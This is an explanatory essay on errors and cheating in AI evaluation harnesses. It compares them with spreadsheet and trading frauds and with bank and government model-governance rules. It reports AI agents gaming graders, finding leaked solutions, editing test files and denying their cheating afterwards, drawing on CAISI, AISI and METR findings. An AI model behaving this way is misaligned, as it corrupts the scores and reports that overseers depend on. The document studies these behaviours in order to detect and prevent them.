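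### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

Truong and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 to review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, giving it each question, the official answer and several responses. About 30 of the questions had faults, and 93% of those faults were in the grading rather than in the question or the answer key. When o1 called a question faulty, it was right 98% of the time. Truong and colleagues do not report o1's recall, so the number of faults it missed is unclear.

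The SWE-Bench Pro audit gives a rough estimate of recall on harder material. If the engineers' 249 tasks were all truly broken and included all 200 from the agents' review, the agents missed 49, or about a fifth. The agents had a researcher's help and considered only tasks that the filter had already flagged.

Repairing spreadsheets has been harder for AI systems. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested eight of them on business tasks that included debugging, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 34.89% right overall. That score is weak evidence of how well current systems can find bugs in a scorer, because it also covers building spreadsheets and charts, and newer systems have since replaced Opus 4.6.

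AI reviewers do not tire, which solves Colver's problem of boredom, and they can read all 3,700 lines of a harness. The main worry is that AI systems now write much of the code they would review. Suppose an AI system writes a harness with ten errors, and a reviewer normally finds 80% of errors. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the writer's, it should find about eight. But if five of the errors come from a shared misunderstanding, such as how French speakers write thousands, the reviewer will probably miss those five and find about four of the others. A second AI reviewer from the same developer may find the same four.

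Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in evaluation code. The experiments with groups of three show that even people who work separately miss many of the same errors, and Truong and colleagues' method improved as they added AI systems from more organisations. Both results are reasons to use a reviewer from a different developer, together with a person who writes the known-answer tests from the benchmark's documentation without seeing the code. A team can also plant a few errors in its harness to see how many the reviewer finds. Past bugs from the project's own history would make a fairer test than invented ones, because spreadsheet software did well on planted errors but badly on natural ones.

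Sharing a harness creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Everyone's scores come from the same procedure, but one bug affects every result. If Meta had also used LM Eval's version of MMLU in 2023, the 15-point gap between its published score and the leaderboard's, which started the investigation, would not have existed. A team that relies on a shared harness can keep a small second scorer, written independently, and run both scorers on the same stored outputs whenever the harness changes.

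## When the tested system can exploit a scoring error

Running a second scorer on the same outputs shows where the two scorers disagree. It gives much less protection if an AI system has found a weakness that both share and keeps exploiting it.

The landlord's total leaves out her fourth flat only because of where she inserted a row. Her formula does not search for errors that would raise the total. AI developers, however, often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many approaches to a task and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the scorer passes some wrong answers, training can teach the system to produce them, which researchers call reward hacking. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that AI systems may use strategies learned this way in an evaluation.

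### From a few lucky passes to many

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and the scorer has a weakness in 150 of them, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. If no system looks for the weakness, 2% of the wrong answers to those 150 tasks pass by accident. Now suppose AI systems do look for it. A weak system exploits it on 5% of the affected tasks it can't solve, a middling system on half of them and a strong system on all of them.

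| System | Tasks it really solves | Unsolved tasks with the weakness | False passes by accident | False passes by exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 120 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Middling | 300 | 60 | 1.2 | 30 |
| Strong | 450 | 15 | 0.3 | 15 |

Accidental false passes become rarer as systems improve, because better systems give fewer wrong answers. Exploitation adds 1.2 points to the weak system's score, 6 to the middling system's and 3 to the strong system's. The strong system gains less than the middling one only because it has few unsolved tasks. On a harder benchmark where it solved 300 of 500 tasks, it would gain 12 points.

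These errors all raise the score, since a system gains nothing from a scorer that rejects correct answers. They also make the false-pass rate depend on the system's skill at finding weaknesses, so a rate measured on an older system may correct a new system's score too little.

### What CAISI found in its own logs

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman published the results of CAISI's search for cheating in its past evaluations of agents. They define cheating as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation", and divide it into two kinds. In solution contamination, the AI system obtains information that reveals the answer, such as a published solution. In grader gaming, it submits something that meets the scorer's criteria without doing the intended task.

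| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs where cheating produced a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

CAISI presents these figures as lower bounds, because its search may have missed cases. They are also averages over several AI systems, which can hide a larger effect on one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five systems once each on 498 tasks. All five passes obtained by gaming the grader came from o4-mini, so they raised its score by one percentage point and left the other four systems' scores unchanged. On CVE-Bench, several systems found unintended solutions to the same few tasks.

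Failed attempts were much more common. All five systems on SWE-bench Verified edited test files at least once, but the edits never earned a pass because the harness restores the original files before grading.

Later figures come from AISI, the UK government institute that developed Inspect. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each system 475 times in its cybersecurity tests. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. These figures are not comparable with CAISI's, because AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken as a shortcut, while CAISI counts only passes that resulted from cheating.

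Cheating may not increase steadily with ability. CAISI cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading systems cheated in most cases, and more capable systems generally cheated more, but such tasks are unusual. AISI's rates for the three OpenAI systems do not rise steadily from one version to the next, and differences that small could be due to chance. How often systems cheat and how often cheating succeeds may also change separately. On Cybench, CAISI found that only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable systems it tested, had passed by finding solutions online, and they did so four times between them.

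### The trader who supplied his own risk figures

In finance, fraud is a closer precedent for this problem than ordinary spreadsheet errors. John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, fed his own figures into the bank's value-at-risk calculation and had a direct interest in the result. Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) states that his bonus was 30% of any net trading profit above five times his salary. He hid his losses behind fictitious currency options. They grew from $89.8 million at the end of 1999 to $300.8 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001, shortly before the bank discovered them.

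Allfirst allowed Rusnak a value-at-risk of $1.55 million, and its systems rarely showed him above that limit. The figures he supplied included fictitious trades, supposedly made late in the day, that made his position look smaller than it was. Investigators later sampled 58 days and found such entries on 52. Anyone who had looked for these trades in the next day's records would have found that they did not exist.

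Butler (2009), in *The Role of Spreadsheets in the Allied Irish Bank / Allfirst Currency Trading*, points out that the value-at-risk calculation was apparently correct. An auditor could have checked every formula and found no error, because the false numbers came from outside the calculation.

Mittermeir, Clermont and Hodnigg (2008), in *Protecting Spreadsheets against Fraud*, argue that deliberate falsification needs different defences from honest mistakes. A warning about a suspicious formula helps someone who wants to get it right, but a fraudster will ignore it, so auditors have to find the fault without that person's cooperation. Training can backfire by teaching a dishonest employee more about spreadsheets. Auditors also have far less experience to draw on when choosing tests for fraud than for honest errors, which researchers have studied for decades. AI evaluators face the same difficulty,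 because known-answer tests based on old parsing bugs may miss the weakness that the next AI system finds.

### Controls that do not depend on good faith

Thorne and Collins list the controls needed to guard against fraud, including separation of duties, protected formulas, outside records and independent review. Allfirst was weak in all of these, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

Allfirst's treasurer was responsible for both trading profits and the staff who checked the trades. When the traders and the checkers disagreed, he too often sided with the traders. In an evaluation, separating these duties means the tested agent has no access to the scorer, the hidden tests or the reference answers.

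Protecting the calculation means that nobody under review can change it. Mittermeir and his colleagues suggest keeping a spreadsheet's formulas on a server where users can enter data but not edit the calculation. They stress that checking a spreadsheet is pointless unless the checked version is the one in use. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* similarly recommends preventing agents from editing any file used in scoring. It also suggests adding tests the agent cannot see, which can expose a program written only to pass the visible ones.

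But Rusnak didn't need to change a formula. A well-protected scorer can still give a false pass if it accepts the agent's report that the tests succeeded, so the scorer should run the tests itself.

Restricting internet access protects the answers but can also remove legitimate help. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, and in cybersecurity evaluations it lets models install software and visit a list of approved sites. When another evaluator, Scale AI, blocked a site that hosted many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may have come from losing legitimate information there.

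#### Records from outside

The fraud ended because, in January 2002, Allfirst's staff telephoned the Asian banks that had supposedly traded with Rusnak. The banks replied that they had no such options on their books or did not trade them at all. Within two days Rusnak produced twelve written confirmations, which he had made on his own computer with counterfeit logos and saved under the label "fake docs". The telephone calls were better evidence than the documents because the banks' answers did not pass through Rusnak.

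The equivalent in an evaluation is a transcript that the harness records as the agent works, including each command and its result. The agent's own summary is no substitute. According to The Next Web, most of the systems in AISI's tests did not admit to cheating when asked afterwards.

Keeping old records also matters, because they can reveal manipulation that has since stopped. In July 2000 a risk analyst at Allfirst discovered that the exchange rates used to value Rusnak's trades came through Rusnak's own computer, because the bank would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. The bank took until October 2001 to fix this. Its internal auditors were reassured that Rusnak's prices at that time matched an independent source. Investigators later examined older prices and found that he had manipulated them until April 2001, around the time the risk staff obtained a copy of his spreadsheet,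 so the auditors had tested the prices only after he stopped.

An evaluator with stored transcripts can re-examine past runs in the same way. SWE-bench publishes logs of the runs submitted to its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could find future versions of the code in a repository's history, they could use these logs to check how much this had affected earlier results.

#### Reading the passes

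Reviewing only failed tasks misses every false pass, including those obtained by exploitation. A review of passes also needs a sensible sample. In August 2000 Allfirst's auditors checked 25 of the bank's transactions, but only one was a currency option. That option was genuine, although about half of the 63 currency options on the books were fictitious. A random sample of five options would have had a 97% chance of including at least one fake. The auditors had spent most of their effort on transactions that were much harder to falsify.

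Random sampling works less well when cheating is rare. If 1% of an AI system's passes come from exploitation, a random sample of 50 passes has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes a way to search all the transcripts. Three AI reviewers read each transcript, along with the score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating. Each reviewer rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported.

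Knowing the intended solution helped the reviewers notice when an agent had passed in some other way. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected the results. Reviewers can't offer a stronger assurance, because they can miss a kind of cheating that none of them recognises.

Some frauds can be detected only by comparing records. Thorne and Collins describe how workers at the Sellafield nuclear plant copied completed inspection spreadsheets and changed the batch numbers. Each sheet looked genuine on its own, but an inspector noticed that successive batches had suspiciously similar data. A reviewer who reads one transcript at a time could likewise miss an agent that submits nearly the same answer to many different tasks.

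Reviewers also need a clear rule for what counts as cheating. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench forbade looking up any information about a vulnerability, but CAISI considered it reasonable to download and study the program's source code, as a human researcher would. A reviewer who applied the old rule strictly would have rejected legitimate work, so CAISI rewrote the rule.

### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

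Panko and Ordway explain that fraud requires deception as well as harm, so a court has to consider what the accused knew. An evaluator can correct a score without deciding what the tested system knew. The tax authority HM Customs & Excise used software that looked for numbers stored as text, because Excel leaves them out of a total, which makes the tax due too low. Someone may store a number as text by accident or to avoid tax, but the total is wrong either way. Similarly, CAISI considers a measurement invalid if the AI system violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the system's own intent was. It treats a system's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue, which matters for real-world use.

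The evaluator still has to decide how to score a task that the system passed by exploiting a scoring error. METR detected exploitation more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public system it had tested with the same scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, as it normally does. When METR counted them as successes, the result exceeded 16 hours, the limit of what it considers reliable on its current tasks.

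If an evaluator counts runs that exploit a scoring error as successes, the system gets credit for ability it didn't show. Counting those runs as failures may underestimate the system, because it might have solved some of the tasks if the shortcut had not been there. The difference is large enough that a published result should state which rule the evaluator used.

Punishment is harder to carry over from finance to AI evaluation. A court sentenced Rusnak to seven and a half years in prison, as *Rogue trader Rusnak receives prison sentence* reports, which may deter other traders. Marking an AI system's attempt as a failure corrects the score, but it changes later behaviour only if developers use the result in training. Even then, the training might teach the system to avoid detection. CAISI's revised instructions for CVE-Bench warn that a prohibited shortcut will count as a failure. CAISI found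 that the clearer instructions reduced false alarms from its reviewers, but it does not report whether they reduced cheating.

An evaluator has some advantages over a bank, however. Allfirst did not record Rusnak's telephone calls, while a harness can store every command an agent runs. The bank also could not find out what Rusnak would have earned under proper controls, but an evaluator can fix the scoring error and rerun the same AI system on the affected tasks.

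## Ownership, change control and correcting published results

After fixing a scoring error, an evaluator still has to find every published score it affected and tell the people who relied on those scores. This is much easier if there is already a list of evaluations that gives the purpose and owner of each. US banks and the British government keep such lists for their financial models, with mixed results.

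### How US bank regulators rank financial models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of faulty or misused financial models. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

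SR 26-2 advises banks to rank financial models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the result. A bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio, for example. Purpose is what the result is used for, with controlling financial risk and meeting regulatory requirements ranking high. A simple formula that values $50 billion of mortgages therefore deserves more scrutiny than a complicated forecast of branch visits, even if the forecast is more likely to contain errors. For an immaterial calculation, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes in how people use it.

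Banks commonly keep an inventory of their financial models and validate each one before its first use, checking whether it performs as expected and where its limits are. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, SR 26-2 advises the bank to tell users about the limitations and to restrict or monitor the model's use until then.

The regulators also expect "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two documents by the law firm Orrick, quotes the older version of this test as "incentives, competence, and influence". JPMorgan's reviewers seem to have lacked influence, since nobody made the repairs they asked for.

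SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank will not face criticism just for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It is shorter than SR 11-7 and, as Orrick notes, drops the detailed discussion of how to verify computer code.

Its definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, generative AI, and any rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, so hardly any part of an evaluation harness would count. A scorer that compares text is rule-based software, and an AI judge is generative AI. Only a statistical step such as METR's fitted curve would clearly qualify. An evaluator can borrow the ranking by materiality but should list every script that can change a published number, however simple.

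### A named owner for every calculation

Britain's rules came out of a failed competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that First had beaten Virgin to the contract, and in October it cancelled the competition.

The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) explains that the department wanted protection in case the winner became insolvent, so it could require a bidder's parent company to promise a loan. To estimate the size of the loan, officials used a financial model that the department had built for something else, sharing the risk of a weak economy between the operator and the government. It had two main faults:

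- **Prices.** The results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as the cash amounts that the operator would need in later years. This made the loans almost 50% too small.
- **Growth.** The calculation assumed that a 1% change in national output would change revenue by about 1.4%, while the department's guidance to bidders used 1.8%. The department wanted a bidder to fail in at most 4.4% of 500 simulated economic scenarios, or 22 of them. At 1.8%, the loans it requested would have let the bidder fail in about 30%, or 150.

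The inquiry found no record that anyone had audited the financial model. But the competition might have failed even with correct figures, because officials also departed from their published method when they set the loans, and treated the two bidders inconsistently.

The government then asked Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments checked their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) counted just under 500 "business critical" models, meaning those that drove major funding decisions, were essential to a department's plans or could do serious damage if wrong.

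Macpherson recommended that one named senior person own each business-critical model throughout its life. Before anyone uses the results, the owner confirms that the checks were appropriate, that users understand the limitations and that the intended use is suitable. The owner doesn't have to be a specialist but must ask the right questions, and should stop the results from being used if they cannot sign off. The owner must confirm these points again before the model is used for a new purpose, which might have exposed the problems with the rail calculation.

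*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) is the current guidance for all government analysis, including simple spreadsheets and AI. The amount of checking depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. Someone other than the person who did the work must check it, however small the job. Departments should publish a list of their critical calculations at least once a year.

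Departments have followed these principles unevenly. Nine years after Macpherson's review, the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models, though departments used at least six definitions of the term. Only nine of 17 departments had published lists of these models since the review, and only four of the nine had updated theirs since January 2017. The person checking a calculation usually worked in the same team as its author. Auditors of one department's accounts found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two financial models that nobody had independently verified. The department corrected both errors before publication.

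### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment firm, chose shares with a computer program that needed little human involvement. One part of the program estimated risks, and another, the optimiser, weighed those risks against expected returns to build a portfolio. *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong.

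Some risk figures reached the optimiser as percentages and others as decimals. The code failed to convert the decimals, so the optimiser gave too little weight to risks common to many shares, such as a slump in one industry.

For example, suppose that a share has a risk of 20% from its own business and 15% from its industry. If the two are independent, the textbook formula gives a total of √(20² + 15²), or 25%. If the industry risk arrives as 0.15 and is never converted to 15, the total is √(20² + 0.15²), which is barely more than 20%. A portfolio full of companies from one industry then looks much safer than it is. Clients complained that their portfolios were too concentrated in certain industries.

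Two programmers wrote the faulty link between the two parts, and nobody independently checked their work. The firm ran simulations before introducing the new version, but they did not reveal the error. A unit check or a known-answer test like the one above would probably have exposed it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The firm started using the faulty code |
| June 2009 | An employee found the error while testing a newer version and urged an immediate repair. A senior official told those who knew to keep quiet and leave the repair until the next version |
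| September 2009 | Colleagues admitted the error to a London team that was investigating clients' complaints. The investment committee approved a repair, but some members did not know that it was one |
| October 2009 | The senior official told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes |
| November 2009 | The firm finished repairing the code, and an employee told the chief executive |
| March 2010 | The firm told the SEC, which had announced an inspection |
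| April 2010 | The firm told its clients |

The senior official was Barr Rosenberg, who had created the program. While he and others kept the error secret, the firm told one client that market volatility explained its poor results and told another that the disabled risk controls were working.

The error cost clients about $217 million across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios. The firm repaid them and paid a $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. According to the SEC (2012), these were its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. It took no action against a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive about the error and later cooperated with investigators.

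Most of the charges concerned what the firm told its clients or failed to tell them, but the SEC also faulted the firm's research centre for poor control of coding, so the bug itself mattered legally. The bug probably also caused most of the financial harm, because the faulty code ran for about 26 months before anyone found the error and only another three or four months afterwards. If the losses had built up evenly, only 10% to 14% would have come after the discovery. Without the concealment, the firm would still have had a costly mistake to correct, but the case against it would have been much weaker.

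A written rule at AXA Rosenberg already required staff to tell top management about any breakdown in controls that caused an actual loss of $25,000 or a potential loss of $100,000. The average loss per affected portfolio was about $357,000. The rule failed because the man who ordered staff to keep quiet also led the small group that had full access to the code. As part of the settlement, the firm agreed to let staff report problems anonymously and to have a consultant review how it recorded errors and kept old versions of its code.

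Britain's Department for Education responded very differently to an error in its schools funding for 2024–25. According to the Government Analysis Function, the department investigated why its checks had missed the error, then commissioned an independent review and published it. The reviewers praised the team for taking responsibility.

### Ranking evaluations by the decision they feed

Materiality carries over to AI evaluation more easily than most of the banking rules, because an evaluator can usually say what a score is for. Here is one possible ranking, using checks from earlier sections:

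| Use of the score | Checks before use | Response to an error |
|---|---|---|
| A place on a leaderboard | Known-answer tests, the reference solution and an empty submission | Correct the table and explain the change |
| A decision to release an AI system | Also a second reader for the scorer, and a sample of passes and fails | Tell whoever made the decision, then rescore every system they compared |
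| A test of whether a dangerous ability is below a safety threshold | Also an independent rebuild of the scorer, and a reviewer from outside the team | Tell the decision-maker at once, before rescoring |

A score close to the threshold also needs a much more careful check than one far below it, even if both come from the same code. Suppose that a developer will not release an AI system that can do more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and that the scorer never passes wrong outputs but may fail correct ones. If the measured score is 18%, the true score is above the threshold if the scorer fails more than 10% of correct outputs. If the measured score is 3%, the scorer would have to fail more than 85% of them.

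Each evaluation also needs a named owner with the authority to hold back or withdraw a score. AXA Rosenberg's experience suggests the owner should not have sole control over who hears about an error, particularly if they also wrote the code. If somebody wants to use a leaderboard score in a safety decision, the evaluation moves up the ranking of evaluations and the owner has to approve it again.

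### Versions, rescoring and the correction notice

A score depends on both the harness and the dataset, so an evaluator should record the version of each with every result, for example "harness 2.3, dataset 1.1". The evaluator should also record the prompt, the scaffold, the settings and the version of any AI judge. If the harness and dataset change at the same time, the evaluator has to run the other combinations to tell which change affected the score, as Peter and colleagues did with the French maths questions.

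Version numbers are of little use if people can change the code or data without leaving a record. A more recent SEC case involved Two Sigma, another investment firm that relies on algorithms. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints* reports that the SEC alleged Two Sigma had known since 2019 that some employees had unrestricted access to data. According to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*, its two advisory companies paid $90 million in penalties and repaid $165 million to funds and accounts, without admitting or denying the charges.

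After repairing a scorer, the evaluator should first confirm that the old version still reproduces the published figure from the stored outputs. Scoring the same outputs with the new version then shows the effect of the repair, if the scorer is ordinary code and not an AI judge.

The evaluator should rescore every AI system, not just the one whose developer complained, and publish the old and new figures with the cause. Here is what a correction might contain for an invented benchmark of 500 questions:

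| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published scores | System A 71.4%, system B 69.8% |
| Corrected scores | System A 71.6%, system B 76.2% |
| Cause | The scorer read "2.000" as 2 |
| Versions | Harness 2.3 replaced by 2.4; dataset 1.1 unchanged |
| Method | Rescored all 500 stored outputs from each system |
| Consequence | System B now leads; the team that chose system A has been told |

If the evaluator replaced the old scores without a notice, readers could not tell whether system B had improved or the scorer had changed. The last entry depends on the inventory, because the evaluator can notify only the people it knows have used the score.

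### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

Recent corrections differ in how much they let a reader compare:

| Correction | What readers could compare |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face replaced its mathematics scorer (2025) | The average change after a rerun of all 3,751 AI systems, and the new ranking |
| The CORE-Bench team regraded answers by hand (2025) | Scores before and after for one AI system in one scaffold |
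| METR removed a mistaken term from its formula (2026) | Old and new time horizons for every AI system |
| Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired faulty tasks (2026) | The change in the scores of 19 agents |
| OpenAI withdrew its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro (2026) | An estimate of the share of broken tasks |

METR came closest to the notice above, because it published the faulty formula beside the correct one. It also reported how much the results depended on choices that were not mistakes. Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available online lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on those tasks, and Anthropic said it had not.

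Rescoring works when the scorer is wrong and the outputs are intact, but if a large share of the tasks are broken, withdrawing the benchmark may be more honest than publishing a new score. We can't tell from these five cases how often evaluators disclose errors, because an error that a team fixed quietly would not be on the list. An evaluator's correction also doesn't reach every copy of the old score, such as one in a developer's launch announcement.

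The standards discussed here do little to oblige evaluators to publish corrections. SR 26-2 concerns a bank's internal management. The AQuA Book comes closer. It says that senior leaders should be open when things go wrong, and "should" in that book means comply or explain why not. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so this expectation presumably applies to its evaluations. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks developers to describe known weaknesses, but it is voluntary.

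AXA Rosenberg had to disclose its error because investment advisers have a legal duty to their clients, and because US law forbids misleading statements in the sale of securities. A developer that sold shares using a score it knew to be wrong might conceivably break that law. An evaluator who only publishes a leaderboard has no comparable clients.

### What the checking costs

Heavy validation can delay an evaluation until it is useless. If a team spends as long checking its harness as professional auditors spend on a large financial model, the developer may have released another AI system before the team finishes. Many organisations told Macpherson's review that lack of time was the biggest obstacle to good checking. Bank regulators have also had to consider the cost of validation. Orrick reports that SR 11-7 led banks to spend heavily on periodic validation and documentation, and that the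 industry thought examiners applied the guidance more rigidly than intended. SR 26-2 gives banks more freedom to do lighter checks on less important calculations.

Much of the work is in checking the harness for the first time. If three readers spend a total of 111 hours on a 3,700-line harness and the team then evaluates ten AI systems with it, the check takes about 11 hours per system. A later change of 100 lines would take the three readers about an hour each. For repeated runs of the same analysis, the AQuA Book advises concentrating on version control and on the data and settings for each run. But a new AI system may produce outputs that expose an old fault, so someone still has to read a sample of its outputs.

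When a decision can't wait, the evaluator can publish a provisional score that lists the unfinished checks. A provisional score suits a leaderboard better than a safety threshold, because people can correct a ranking later but may not be able to undo a release. For a safety decision, the developer could limit access to the AI system until the checks are complete, much as SR 26-2 advises banks to restrict a financial model that they need to use before it has been validated. The AQuA Book also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis without a new review.

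An evaluation's short life is a weaker excuse for leaving a known error in place. Rosenberg also wanted to wait for the next version, and clients kept losing money in the meantime. A benchmark may be obsolete in six months, but a company that chose an AI system because of a wrong score may use that system for years.
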